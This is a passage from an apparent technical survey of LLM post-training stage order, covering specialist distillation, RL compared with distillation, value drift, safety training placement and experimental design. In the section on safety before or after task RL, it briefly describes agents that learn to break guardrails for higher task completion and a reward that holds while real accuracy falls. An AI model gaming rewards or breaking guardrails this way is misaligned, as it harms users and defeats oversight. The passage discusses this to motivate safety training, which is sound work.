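*DeepSeek-V4* claims that distillation largely avoids the performance loss often caused by averaging the specialists' weights or by mixed RL. Four months earlier, DeepSeek had presented mixed RL as the way to avoid forgetting. The claims are compatible, because mixed RL could cause less forgetting than successive stages and still leave the model weaker in each domain than a specialist. Interconnects similarly argues that the new distillation method is popular because improving one ability in an RL run that combines mathematics, programming and agent tasks eventually weakens another.

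DeepSeek's account of V4's post-training includes no experiment that tests the claim that distillation works better than mixed RL. It gives no scores for a model that went through mixed RL from the same starting point, or for the specialists before the merge. V4 also has a new architecture and its own pretraining run, so comparing the finished V4 with V3.2 would not isolate the effect of the change in post-training method.

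XPeng and Reflection published scores for their specialists, which at least show how much of their performance a distilled student retains. XPeng trained a shared SFT model on about 5.28 million examples, then trained four copies of it with RL, each in one domain. It froze these specialists and distilled them into one student.

| Benchmark | Shared SFT model | Specialist | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
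| GSM8K | 90.1 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 65.9 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| MBPP | 69.3 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| HumanEval | 79.9 | 86.6 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 58.4 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| BFCL v4 | 20.5 | 32.0 | 33.7 |

The student kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and about 90% of it on IFEval. It beat the specialist on BFCL v4, perhaps because training in other domains also helped it to call tools. The loss on HumanEval amounts to only four of its 164 problems. XPeng reports an average recovery of 99.9%, which is so high partly because the 114% on agent tasks offsets the 90% on instruction following.

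XPeng's paper cites two problems as its motivation: mixed RL uses one schedule for very different tasks, and when RL stages run in succession, later ones can overwrite what earlier ones taught. Its ablations compare only versions of distillation, so they don't measure either problem.

Reflection merged only two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The merged model, or student, scored slightly below the agentic specialist on AIME 2026 (96.9 against 97.3) and further below it on DeepSWE, a software benchmark (40.2 against 43.4), but above it on SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark (67.1 against 62.2). On long documents, where both specialists taught it, the student scored 78.7, compared with 66.3 for the agentic specialist and 78.0 for the other.

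Reflection also tested for a fault that benchmark averages could miss, which it called split-braining. A student with this fault behaves like one teacher on prompts that resemble that teacher's training data and like the other teacher elsewhere, without combining their abilities. The team looked for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. The model's reasoning held up on these prompts, but it sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, until the prompt looked more clearly like a conversation. Some habits from the agentic specialist had evidently carried over to prompts where they were unwanted.

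### Other ways to combine specialists

| Recipe | Developer | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | SFT, about six specialists, on-policy distillation |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | SFT, mixed RL, twelve specialists, on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | SFT, then two passes of distillation from more than ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | Three specialist RL runs, SFT on their answers, further RL |

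Interconnects credits MiMo-V2-Flash, from January 2026, with the first clear description of a recipe that ends by distilling from several specialists. It also mentions that specialists are practical to train, because developers understand well how to run SFT and RL in one domain and separate groups can do so in parallel. Nathan Lambert says that organizing people is a large part of modern post-training, and Timbers adds that specialists make it easy to involve more people. A company might therefore reasonably prefer specialists even if mixed RL gave an equally good model.

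For Solar Open 2, Upstage first runs mixed RL, mostly on science and mathematics, to produce a general model. It then trains twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and four cover instruction following, human preferences, safety and knowing when not to answer.

SFT on the specialists' answers would be a simpler way to combine them, but the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* argues against it because of exposure bias, which Liu, Yang and colleagues had also described. A student learning twelve domains at once would often make mistakes, and the specialists' answers do not show it how to recover from them. In on-policy distillation, the specialist gives feedback on the student's own answers.

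Upstage does not add a reward for correct answers to the distillation loss, so it doesn't need to compare several answers to the same prompt. With one answer per prompt, the same budget for generating text would cover 16 times as many prompts as it would with groups of 16. Upstage accepts that the student then has little chance of surpassing its teachers, because the loss is lowest when the student matches them.

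Reflection's experience supports part of this argument. Before distillation, it fine-tuned Beam's student on both specialists' SFT data and on answers the specialists had generated. SFT alone did not recover both specialists' performance, and distillation closed the remaining gap. But the generated answers were important for reaching the specialists' level, so Reflection treats SFT as preparation for on-policy distillation, not an alternative to it.

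Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead follows SFT on the specialists' answers with more RL, much as V3.2 did. According to Interconnects, it is closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to V4. RL trains a model on its own samples, so it can correct some of the errors left by SFT on other models' text. Unlike distillation alone, it can also reward the final model for outperforming every specialist. The drawback is that the last RL stage again has to balance all the domains in one run, the difficulty that V4's designers wanted to avoid.

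For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia distils the specialists into a student, trains new specialists and distils again. The second pass lets improvements spread between domains, so a programming specialist may benefit from mathematics that the first student learned from another teacher. This resembles the rounds of Llama 3, except that improvements pass from one round to the next through the specialists' token probabilities instead of selected answers. As with Llama 3, a better score after the second pass would not by itself show whether the gain came from repeating the process or from more training.

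Nvidia also found that teachers from different training pipelines combine badly, so a team cannot simply collect the best available model for every domain. Xu notes that teachers usually share a tokenizer and a lineage with the student. V4's specialists all start from one base model, and XPeng's from one SFT checkpoint. Teachers that format or reason differently could pull the student in different directions on similar prompts, even if all their answers were correct. A student that starts out very different from a teacher would also write text that the teacher rarely produces, and the teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide on such text.

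### Distillation from a stronger model

Alibaba's comparison for Qwen3 is the clearest published test of on-policy distillation against RL. Alibaba trained its smaller models first on answers from larger Qwen3 models and then with on-policy distillation. To test the second step, it took the 8-billion-parameter model after the first step and continued training with either RL or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions in both runs. Scores in brackets are Pass@64.

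| Benchmark | Before | After RL | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

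Distillation scored higher than RL on every benchmark and took about a tenth of the computing time. Alibaba also reports that distillation raised Pass@64 while RL left it unchanged, which suggests that a teacher can show the student solutions it would not have found itself. The evidence for this is thin, because each rise amounts to only one problem on a 30-problem test. Distillation's lead in ordinary accuracy is much larger, at 6.8 points on AIME 2024 and 10 on AIME 2025.

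The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher. This was reasonable for Alibaba, which had already built the larger models and could use them for several small ones. A company without a strong teacher would first have to train or obtain one. The experiment compares one RL run with one distillation run, and does not show whether RL after distillation would have improved the model further.

Meta uses that order for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for consumer hardware. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT, then on-policy distillation from the much larger Muse Spark, then RL with several kinds of reward. Meta reports that the distillation stage consistently led to better results after RL than going straight from SFT to RL, but gives no scores with this statement. This could be because, as with a cold start, the model then produces more correct answers for RL to reward. But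 the better branch also had an extra stage of training, as did the DPO branch in the Tulu 3 comparison.

Placing RL after distillation also removes the limit that Upstage accepted. The small student model can copy what its larger teacher does well, then improve on tasks where its own rewards guide it better than the teacher does. If distillation came last, the student would move back towards the teacher on those tasks too.

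Neither recipe resolves the question for a developer's largest model, which has no stronger in-house teacher. For V4, DeepSeek made teachers that are each stronger in one domain, which still required RL. If each of ten specialists needed an RL run as long as Alibaba's, the runs would take 179,200 GPU hours in total, and a distillation stage of 1,800 hours would add only 1%. The tenfold saving in Alibaba's experiment is therefore a poor guide to the total compute needed for a flagship model. The more relevant comparison is between ten specialist runs followed by distillation and one mixed RL run with the same total compute, but DeepSeek's account of V4's post-training does not include it.

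## Effects of stage order on values and safety behaviour

Most comparisons of stage orders test abilities such as mathematics and programming, but the stages also influence which opinions a model expresses and which requests it refuses. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on opinions directly, using survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree. The evidence on safety is weaker, because it comes mainly from complete recipes that each used one order.

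### Five paths with the same opinions

The questions come from OpinionQA, a dataset based on Pew Research Center surveys from 2017 to 2021. Liu and colleagues compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained on half of these, each reworded in 25 ways, and used the other half only for testing.

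For each pair, the team built eleven training mixtures, raising the share of examples that favoured the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In SFT, the model was trained to copy the favoured group's answer. In DPO, that answer was the preferred response and the other group's was the rejected one. In GRPO, each time a prompt came up, the reward function sampled one group's answer as the target, with probabilities set by the mixture, and scored eight sampled responses against it.

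The team trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. Every path began with SFT because the base models chose the first option on about 95% or more of questions. In the main experiment, the last stage used the unbalanced mixture and any earlier stages used balanced data, so the last stage usually started from a model with no strong preference.

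The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, leaving out answers that match neither group. The amplification score measures how far this share goes beyond the training mixture:

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}, \qquad \text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the first group's share of the training examples, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers that match the first and second groups. Suppose 60% of the examples favour Democrats, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 75 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 23 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score is 75/98, or 0.765, and its amplification score is 0.165, or 16.5 points.

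The table shows the published scores averaged over the three pairs of groups, for questions that training covered. Each score is an average over the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%. On this scale, a model that always sided with the larger group would score 25, and one that always stayed neutral would score −25.

| Path | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
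| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. DPO before GRPO had the lowest average score, and reversing those two stages roughly tripled it. The ranking varied by model, however, and for Qwen3, GRPO straight after SFT amplified the imbalance less than DPO then GRPO on all three pairs of groups.

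On questions that training had not covered, the models moved in the direction of the mixture but usually by less than the mixture itself, so most scores on those questions were negative.

### Why DPO might weaken a later GRPO stage

Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that GRPO has less to learn from afterwards. If a model chooses one of two options with 95% probability, all eight samples match about 66% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal when they do. At 60% probability, they match less than 2% of the time. DPO can still have a strong effect after GRPO because its pairs always contain both answers, so it doesn't need varied samples.

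Confidence measurements are consistent with this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence after balanced training was below 0.25 for SFT alone and about 0.7 for SFT then DPO. But the explanation remains a hypothesis, because the team did not test whether restoring the variety of samples after DPO would bring amplification back. An average score of 4.4 means that the final GRPO stage still moved the models about 29 points away from neutral, compared with about 42 points for DPO straight after SFT.

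Part of the amplification comes from the scoring method, which counts only a model's most likely answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would match a 60% mixture exactly, but its most likely answer would always be Democratic, so its amplification score would be 40 points. With a second score based on full probability distributions, amplification persisted but was lower, especially after SFT alone. According to the paper, the ranking of the paths may depend on which score is used.

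Multiple-choice data has other limits. The most common answer can differ between two groups even when their members' views are nearly the same, and choosing an option number is very different from discussing abortion with a user. When the models reasoned before choosing, their agreement scores followed the training mixture closely and amplification largely disappeared.

### Removing an existing preference

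A second experiment started from models that already had a preference. Liu and colleagues used SFT on the party questions to train eleven versions of each base model, each on a different mixture. The Llama versions ranged from agreeing completely with Republicans to agreeing almost completely with Democrats. The team then varied the mixture in the final stage to find one that made the model agree equally with both parties. In this experiment, the "SFT" path had a second SFT stage.

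| Path | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

*Number of starting models, out of eleven, that no final mixture made neutral.*

A second SFT stage removed the preference from every starting model, with a final mixture between 40% and 60%. DPO neutralized a strong preference only with a clear majority of opposing answers. In the detailed analysis of Llama, DPO before GRPO retained the most influence from the starting model. That order had amplified its last mixture least, so low amplification does not mean that a model is easy to correct.

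Two features of the design make the methods hard to compare. The learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO, which could partly explain SFT's ability to overwrite earlier training. The three-stage paths also used the original mixture in both of the first two stages, which gave them more training on the preference that the last stage had to remove. The comparison between the two orders of DPO and GRPO avoids the second problem, but its result depends on the model. OLMo 2 reached neutrality from every starting point with DPO last, while Qwen3 did better with GRPO last.

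### Opinions in open-ended answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions models expressed in free text. They post-trained Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion. They asked successive checkpoints 550 questions on eleven topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The paper's main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in the average probability of one of these stances between the start and end of a training stage.

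SFT changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Most of that change came within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

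The datasets themselves had similar leanings. In WildChat, 72% of the examples related to the test topics were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach general instruction following, so they can change a model's expressed values without intending to.

The team then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO with two public preference datasets. With one of them, UltraFeedback, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration fell by 0.10 after PPO, 0.12 after DPO and 0.17 after SimPO, all less than half the 0.38 change from SFT on WildChat. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for action on climate change by 0.27, both more than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca. These two increases don't fit Bhatia and colleagues' description of the drift from preference optimization as minimal.

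One suspected reason that preference training changed little is that the two responses in a pair usually differ in style, not in the position they take. A test of this explanation used pairs of responses to 9,453 prompts, with one response in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. A preference stage can therefore change a model's values considerably if the paired responses express different values.

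The difference between the algorithms is less certain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty and SimPO's to its fixed target margin, and PPO did allow more drift when the KL penalty was weaker. But DPO used a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two, which may also have contributed to the difference.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that SFT strongly affects expressed opinions and that DPO does not easily reverse a position the model already expresses. Their results seem to conflict on how much later stages matter. DPO and GRPO both produced large changes in the five-path study, whereas ordinary preference data produced smaller ones in *Value Drifts*. The data explains much of this difference, because every pair in the five-path study set one group's opinion against the other's, as did the synthetic pairs in *Value Drifts*.

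The results for RL also differ. In the five-path study, GRPO moved opinions substantially, using a reward that directly favoured one group's answer and no KL penalty. In *Value Drifts*, PPO used a learned reward model and a KL penalty, and it left opinions almost unchanged even with the synthetic pairs. So neither result describes RL in general. *Value Drifts* always put a single preference stage after SFT, so only the five-path study provides evidence about the order of later stages.

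### Safety throughout Llama 2's recipe

Safety training has to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Meta added safety data to each kind of training for Llama 2-Chat instead of giving safety a separate stage.

Meta first included adversarial prompts with safe answers in the general SFT data. Touvron and colleagues report that the model soon wrote safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators'. So after a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to RLHF for safety, using its safety reward model and harder adversarial prompts.

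In PPO, helpfulness and safety shared one reward:

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x, y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. If an answer to an ordinary prompt scores 0.90 for helpfulness but 0.10 for safety, its reward is 0.10 before rescaling, so its helpfulness cannot make up for its low safety score. At this threshold, the safety model flagged 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

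In the third step, context distillation, Meta put a safety instruction in front of adversarial prompts, collected the answers, and fine-tuned the model to give them without the instruction. The paper lists this step last but describes it as a quick way to improve answers that RLHF could then refine, so the three steps were not strictly consecutive.

| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety SFT | Reading the model's answers | Detailed safe answers after a few thousand demonstrations |
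| Safety RLHF | Reward-model scores before and after | Fewer very unsafe answers, with helpfulness preserved |
| Context distillation | Safety scores with and without it | Better answers where the original was poor, sometimes worse where it was good |

Because of the last result, Meta kept a distilled answer only if the safety reward model preferred it to the original.

Meta also varied the amount of safety data. It fine-tuned six versions of the pretrained model, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. More safety data improved the safety scores considerably and left average helpfulness unchanged, but it also increased false refusals. False refusals stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts and were much more common on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

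Most of these tests used Meta's own reward models as judges, so they have the same bias as Meta's first comparison with ChatGPT. The tests support including safety data in both SFT and RLHF, but Meta did not test the steps in a different order.

### Falling safety scores in Tulu 3

Tulu 3 included safety data in SFT but not in RLVR, so its results indicate how well the effects of early safety training last. The scores below are averages over six safety tests.

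| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO lowered the average safety score by 5.9 points at 8B and 5.4 at 70B. RLVR then lowered it by another 1.7 and 0.7 points, so most of the loss came before RL. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the 0.7-point drop is more than chance.

The criteria used to choose the preference pairs may explain the drop in safety during DPO. GPT-4o's ratings did not cover harmlessness, so a cautious refusal could easily lose to a fuller answer. *Value Drifts* offers some indirect support, as it found that training on UltraFeedback, which uses the same criteria as Tulu 3, made neutral answers less common on all three topics it reports figures for. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals. Putting a preference stage before RL doesn't establish safety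 unless its comparisons reward safe behaviour.

### Safety before or after task RL

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) argues for training safety preferences before task RL. Its example is a web agent that changes records on a user's behalf. SFT teaches the agent to write valid tool calls, DPO teaches it to respect guardrails, and RL then rewards it for completing tasks. Verma argues that without the DPO stage, the agent would learn during RL to break a guardrail for a slightly higher completion rate. The DPO pairs compare a permitted and a forbidden action on the same web page, so they meet the condition that Tulu 3's ratings did not.

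The book supports the general danger with the example of a search agent whose training reward stayed at 0.50 while its real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This shows that accuracy can fall while reward holds steady, but it doesn't test safety or stage order. The argument also has a gap, because if RL weakens a guardrail when doing so raises reward, it may weaken one taught in an earlier stage too, unless something in the RL stage still protects it.

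Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) also suggests that early stages matter. It reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT, not from RL. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

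The five-path study also suggests that a preference is more durable if it is present from the start. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had finished three stages with a Democratic preference and fine-tuned them further on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 28% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 83% for models that had first leaned Republican. If safety behaviour follows the same pattern, further fine-tuning might easily undo a late stage that reverses unsafe habits, which matters for models with public weights.

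The argument for placing safety and preference training last is that no later stage can erode it. DeepSeek-R1 adds safety and helpfulness rewards only near the end of its final RL stage, and Nemotron 3 Super ends its RL stages with RLHF. A late stage can also correct problems that task RL has created, which developers cannot anticipate during early training. The result for a second SFT stage supports the concern about erosion. If new SFT data can remove any earlier preference, a recipe that returns to SFT after RL needs safety examples in that data too.

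There is little direct evidence that placing safety training late makes models safer. DeepSeek's published scores for R1's intermediate models cover ability and general preference, but not safety. Llama 2's safety scores improved after safety RLHF, but no long stage of task RL came before it. None of the recipes, whether they place safety training early or late, includes a run that moves the same safety data from before task RL to after it.

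Developers can also train for safety before and after task RL and keep safety prompts in the RL stage. Llama 2's combined reward is an early example of including safety in RL, since it penalized unsafe answers while the model was learning to be helpful. For an agent, the equivalent would be to withhold the reward for a completed task if the agent broke a guardrail while doing it. That would directly address the gap in Verma's argument, though it would work only as well as the checker that detects violations.

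## How to test a stage order

To compare two stage orders, a team trains copies of the same base model on the same material in each order and evaluates the finished models. Developers of large models almost never publish such a comparison, and the closest experiments usually change something besides the order too.

### What to hold fixed

A fair test uses the same base model, prompts, total compute, tuning effort and checkpoint selection rule for every order.

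The choice of base model can affect scores much more than the stage order does. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on Tulu 3's SFT data. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B then scored 31.5, Qwen 2.5 7B 49.4 and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B 56.4. That 25-point range is twice what DPO and RLVR together later added to the Llama model's score. Comparing recipes built on different base models therefore provides little evidence about their stage orders.

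An order can also look better because one of its stages introduces new prompts. In the Tulu 3 experiments, DPO on prompts that SFT had not used worked slightly better than DPO on reused ones. Expanding a preference dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts did not improve average performance.

Responses are harder to hold fixed than prompts when comparing stage orders. Preference pairs that include the SFT model's answers suit a DPO stage straight after SFT, but they are out of date if RL comes first. A team testing the order can reuse the old pairs, which favours the original order, or have the RL-trained model answer the same prompts, which changes the data. Running the late DPO stage once with each set of pairs would show how much this choice affects the results.

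A branch with an extra stage uses more total compute, as in Tulu 3's start-point test. One remedy is to train the shorter branch for longer. The 8B model's DPO stage took 10 hours on 8 GPUs, so the branch without DPO would need about 10 more hours of RL on the same GPUs to match it. Using the same number of prompts doesn't equalize compute. When Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same preference prompts, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in compute.

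Reusing a learning rate tuned for one stage order when testing another can reverse which order scores higher. Lambert and colleagues saw a similar reversal when comparing two preference mixtures for the 70B model. The table shows average scores after DPO.

| Learning rate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 71.17 | 74.35 |

Mixture 1 leads by 1.6 points at the higher learning rate, but mixture 2 leads by 3.2 points at the lower one. The ranking of two stage orders could also depend on the learning rate, because DPO after RL starts from a different model than DPO after SFT and may need smaller updates. Each order therefore needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials. Li used a single learning rate for every method, which removes one difference between them but may favour the methods that suit that rate.

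Software bugs can have the same effect as poor tuning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traces the apparent advantage of two mixed methods to bugs that weakened the SFT model they were compared with. The more serious bug made the optimizer use only the first part of each batch. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. The paper also attributes the weak SFT baseline in *SRFT* to poorly chosen settings. *SRFT* is one of the few studies to have run SFT and RL in both orders, and its finding that SFT works worse after RL may have a similar problem.

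The rule for choosing checkpoints can also affect which stage order scores best. For the 8B model, Lambert and colleagues evaluated RLVR checkpoints every 100 steps and kept the one with the best MATH and IFEval results. Some other runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but did worse on other benchmarks.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints also inflates its score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best one scores about 0.8 points too high on average. The bias is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but it can still let an order with ten candidates beat an equally good order with only one. The team should fix the number of candidates in advance and use separate tests for the final comparison.

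Each order needs repeated runs. Li found that the training software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so supposedly different runs were identical. After the fix, DPO scores at 3B had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

The scores of Tulu 3's three 70B SFT runs had a standard deviation of 1.33 points. If finished models vary as much and each order has three independent runs, the standard error of the difference between the orders' averages is $1.33 \times \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 1.1 points. The difference must be at least about 3 points to be significant at the 5% level. Starting both orders from the same three SFT checkpoints can make the test more sensitive, because an unusually good checkpoint raises the scores of both orders.

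### The number of orders and their cost

If SFT, preference optimization and RL are each used at most once, there are 15 possible sequences: 3 with one stage, 6 with two and 6 with three. If SFT must come first, five remain: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL, and SFT followed by both in either order. These are the five paths in the opinion study.

If stages can repeat, the three stage types form $3^n$ sequences of $n$ stages. That makes 120 sequences of up to four stages and 1,092 of up to six. DeepSeek-R1's order of SFT, RL, SFT and RL is one of 81 four-stage sequences, not counting different choices of data or rewards.

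A team needs a way to choose which stage orders to test first. Zhao and colleagues distinguish stages that bring new behaviour within the model's reach, stages that improve behaviour it can already produce, and stages that preserve or transfer what it has learned. If a model almost never solves the target problems, for example, the first orders tested should begin with a stage that brings solutions within reach. *What Broke & Why* instead orders stages by cost and dependency. It puts SFT first because SFT is cheap and RL needs valid attempts to score, and it puts RL last because RL is the most expensive and fragile stage. Both approaches can narrow the choice, but the team still needs to test the orders that remain.

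Ai2 published the running times of Tulu 3's final RL runs, which can be used to estimate roughly how much compute the test would take. Three of the five paths contain RL, so testing each with three seeds takes nine RL runs.

| Model | Published RL run | GPU hours for one run | GPU hours for nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 65 hours on 8 GPUs | 520 | 4,680 |
| 70B | 60 hours on 48 GPUs | 2,880 | 25,920 |
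| 405B | 46 hours on 256 GPUs | About 11,800 | About 106,000 |

The team can save a third of this by using the same RL run for SFT–RL and SFT–RL–DPO. Six runs would then take 3,120, 17,280 and about 70,700 GPU hours at the three sizes. But one unlucky RL run would affect both paths.

These figures leave out the other stages and tuning. At 70B, SFT took 3,200 GPU hours, more than RL, and DPO took 1,216. If the team tried four KL penalties for each run, as in Tulu 3's start-point test, the nine runs at 70B would become 36 and take 103,680 GPU hours. The 405B estimate is also low because Ai2 stopped that run early for lack of compute.

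Reasoning models can take far more compute. Alibaba's RL run on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 17,920 GPU hours, about 34 times as many as Tulu 3's 8B run, although the hardware may differ. Nine such runs would take about 161,000 GPU hours.

Small experiments use much less compute. Li completed about 240 runs in about 235 GPU hours, less than half of what one Tulu 3 RL run at 8B used. But the study's ranking of methods changed with model size, so a small pilot is better for eliminating orders that clearly fail than for choosing between two close ones.

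### Four kinds of evidence

Reports support their stage orders with four kinds of evidence, which answer different questions.

| Evidence | Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores after each stage | The model before and after a stage | Whether the model improved at that point | What the stage would do in another position |
| Removal of a stage | The whole recipe with and without it | Whether the recipe benefits from the stage in that position | Whether another position would be better |
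| Changed starting checkpoint | The same stage started from two models | Which model is the better starting point | Why it is better, if its data or compute also differed |
| Swap of two stages | The same stages in both orders | Which order works better in that set-up | Whether the recipe needs both stages |

Suppose a team publishes a recipe of SFT, then DPO, then RL, and the model scores 50, 60 and 62 after the three stages. DPO appears to account for most of the improvement after SFT, and RL hardly seems worth running. These invented scores show what the team might have found by running all five paths.

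| Path | Final score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 50 |
| SFT, DPO | 60 |
| SFT, RL | 63 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 62 |
| SFT, RL, DPO | 66 |

RL adds 13 points straight after SFT but only 2 after DPO. DPO adds 10 points straight after SFT and 3 after RL. The two stages correct many of the same faults, so whichever runs first produces the larger gain. If the team dropped RL because of its 2-point gain, it would release a model that scores 60, when running SFT, RL and then DPO could have produced one that scores 66.

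Removing DPO from the published recipe raises the score from 62 to 63, which wrongly suggests that DPO is useless. Starting RL from the SFT and DPO checkpoints compares the same two scores, so it leads to the same mistake. Only swapping DPO and RL shows that DPO is worth keeping and belongs after RL.

Scores after each stage are the most common evidence because developers evaluate their checkpoints anyway. The scores for DeepSeek-R1's intermediate models are an example. As Liu and colleagues point out in the opinion study, each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages.

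Removing the last stage requires no new training, because the team already has the checkpoint from before it. Removing an earlier stage requires rerunning every later stage. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) compares GRPO with and without SFT beforehand. GRPO alone reached 35.00%, but it reached 69.30% after SFT on eight corrupted examples that taught only the form of an answer. Comparing only full SFT with no SFT might have made it look as if RL needs good demonstrations of reasoning, so a removal test is more informative if it also tries a minimal version of the stage.

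*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares SFT and on-policy distillation as preparation for RLVR. Both branches start from Qwen3-4B-Base and use the same mathematics dataset for the first stage, then a second dataset for RLVR. Because each branch has two stages, the comparison avoids the extra stage that complicates Tulu 3's start-point test. The branches may still differ in compute, because distillation has to generate answers and run a teacher model on them.

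A test of stage order alone has to keep each method's data the same when the stages are swapped. The opinion study always used the unbalanced data in the last stage, so reversing DPO and GRPO also changed which method used that data. Its results show the combined effect of changing both the order and each method's data.

### Warning signs during training

A team that cannot train with the stages swapped can still watch for signs that one stage has prepared the model badly for the next, though each sign can also have causes unrelated to stage order.

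| Sign | Measurement | Possible problem with the order | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward variance within groups | Share of prompts whose samples all earn the same reward | An earlier stage left the model too weak or its answers too similar | Prompts that are too hard or too easy |
| Fast KL growth | Average log-ratio to an earlier checkpoint | The stage is undoing earlier training | A high learning rate |
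| Falling output diversity | Entropy, or the number of different answers to one prompt | A stage has narrowed the choice of answers before RL | A low sampling temperature |
| Loss of earlier skills | The full set of tests after every stage | A later stage is overwriting an earlier one | A change in answer format |

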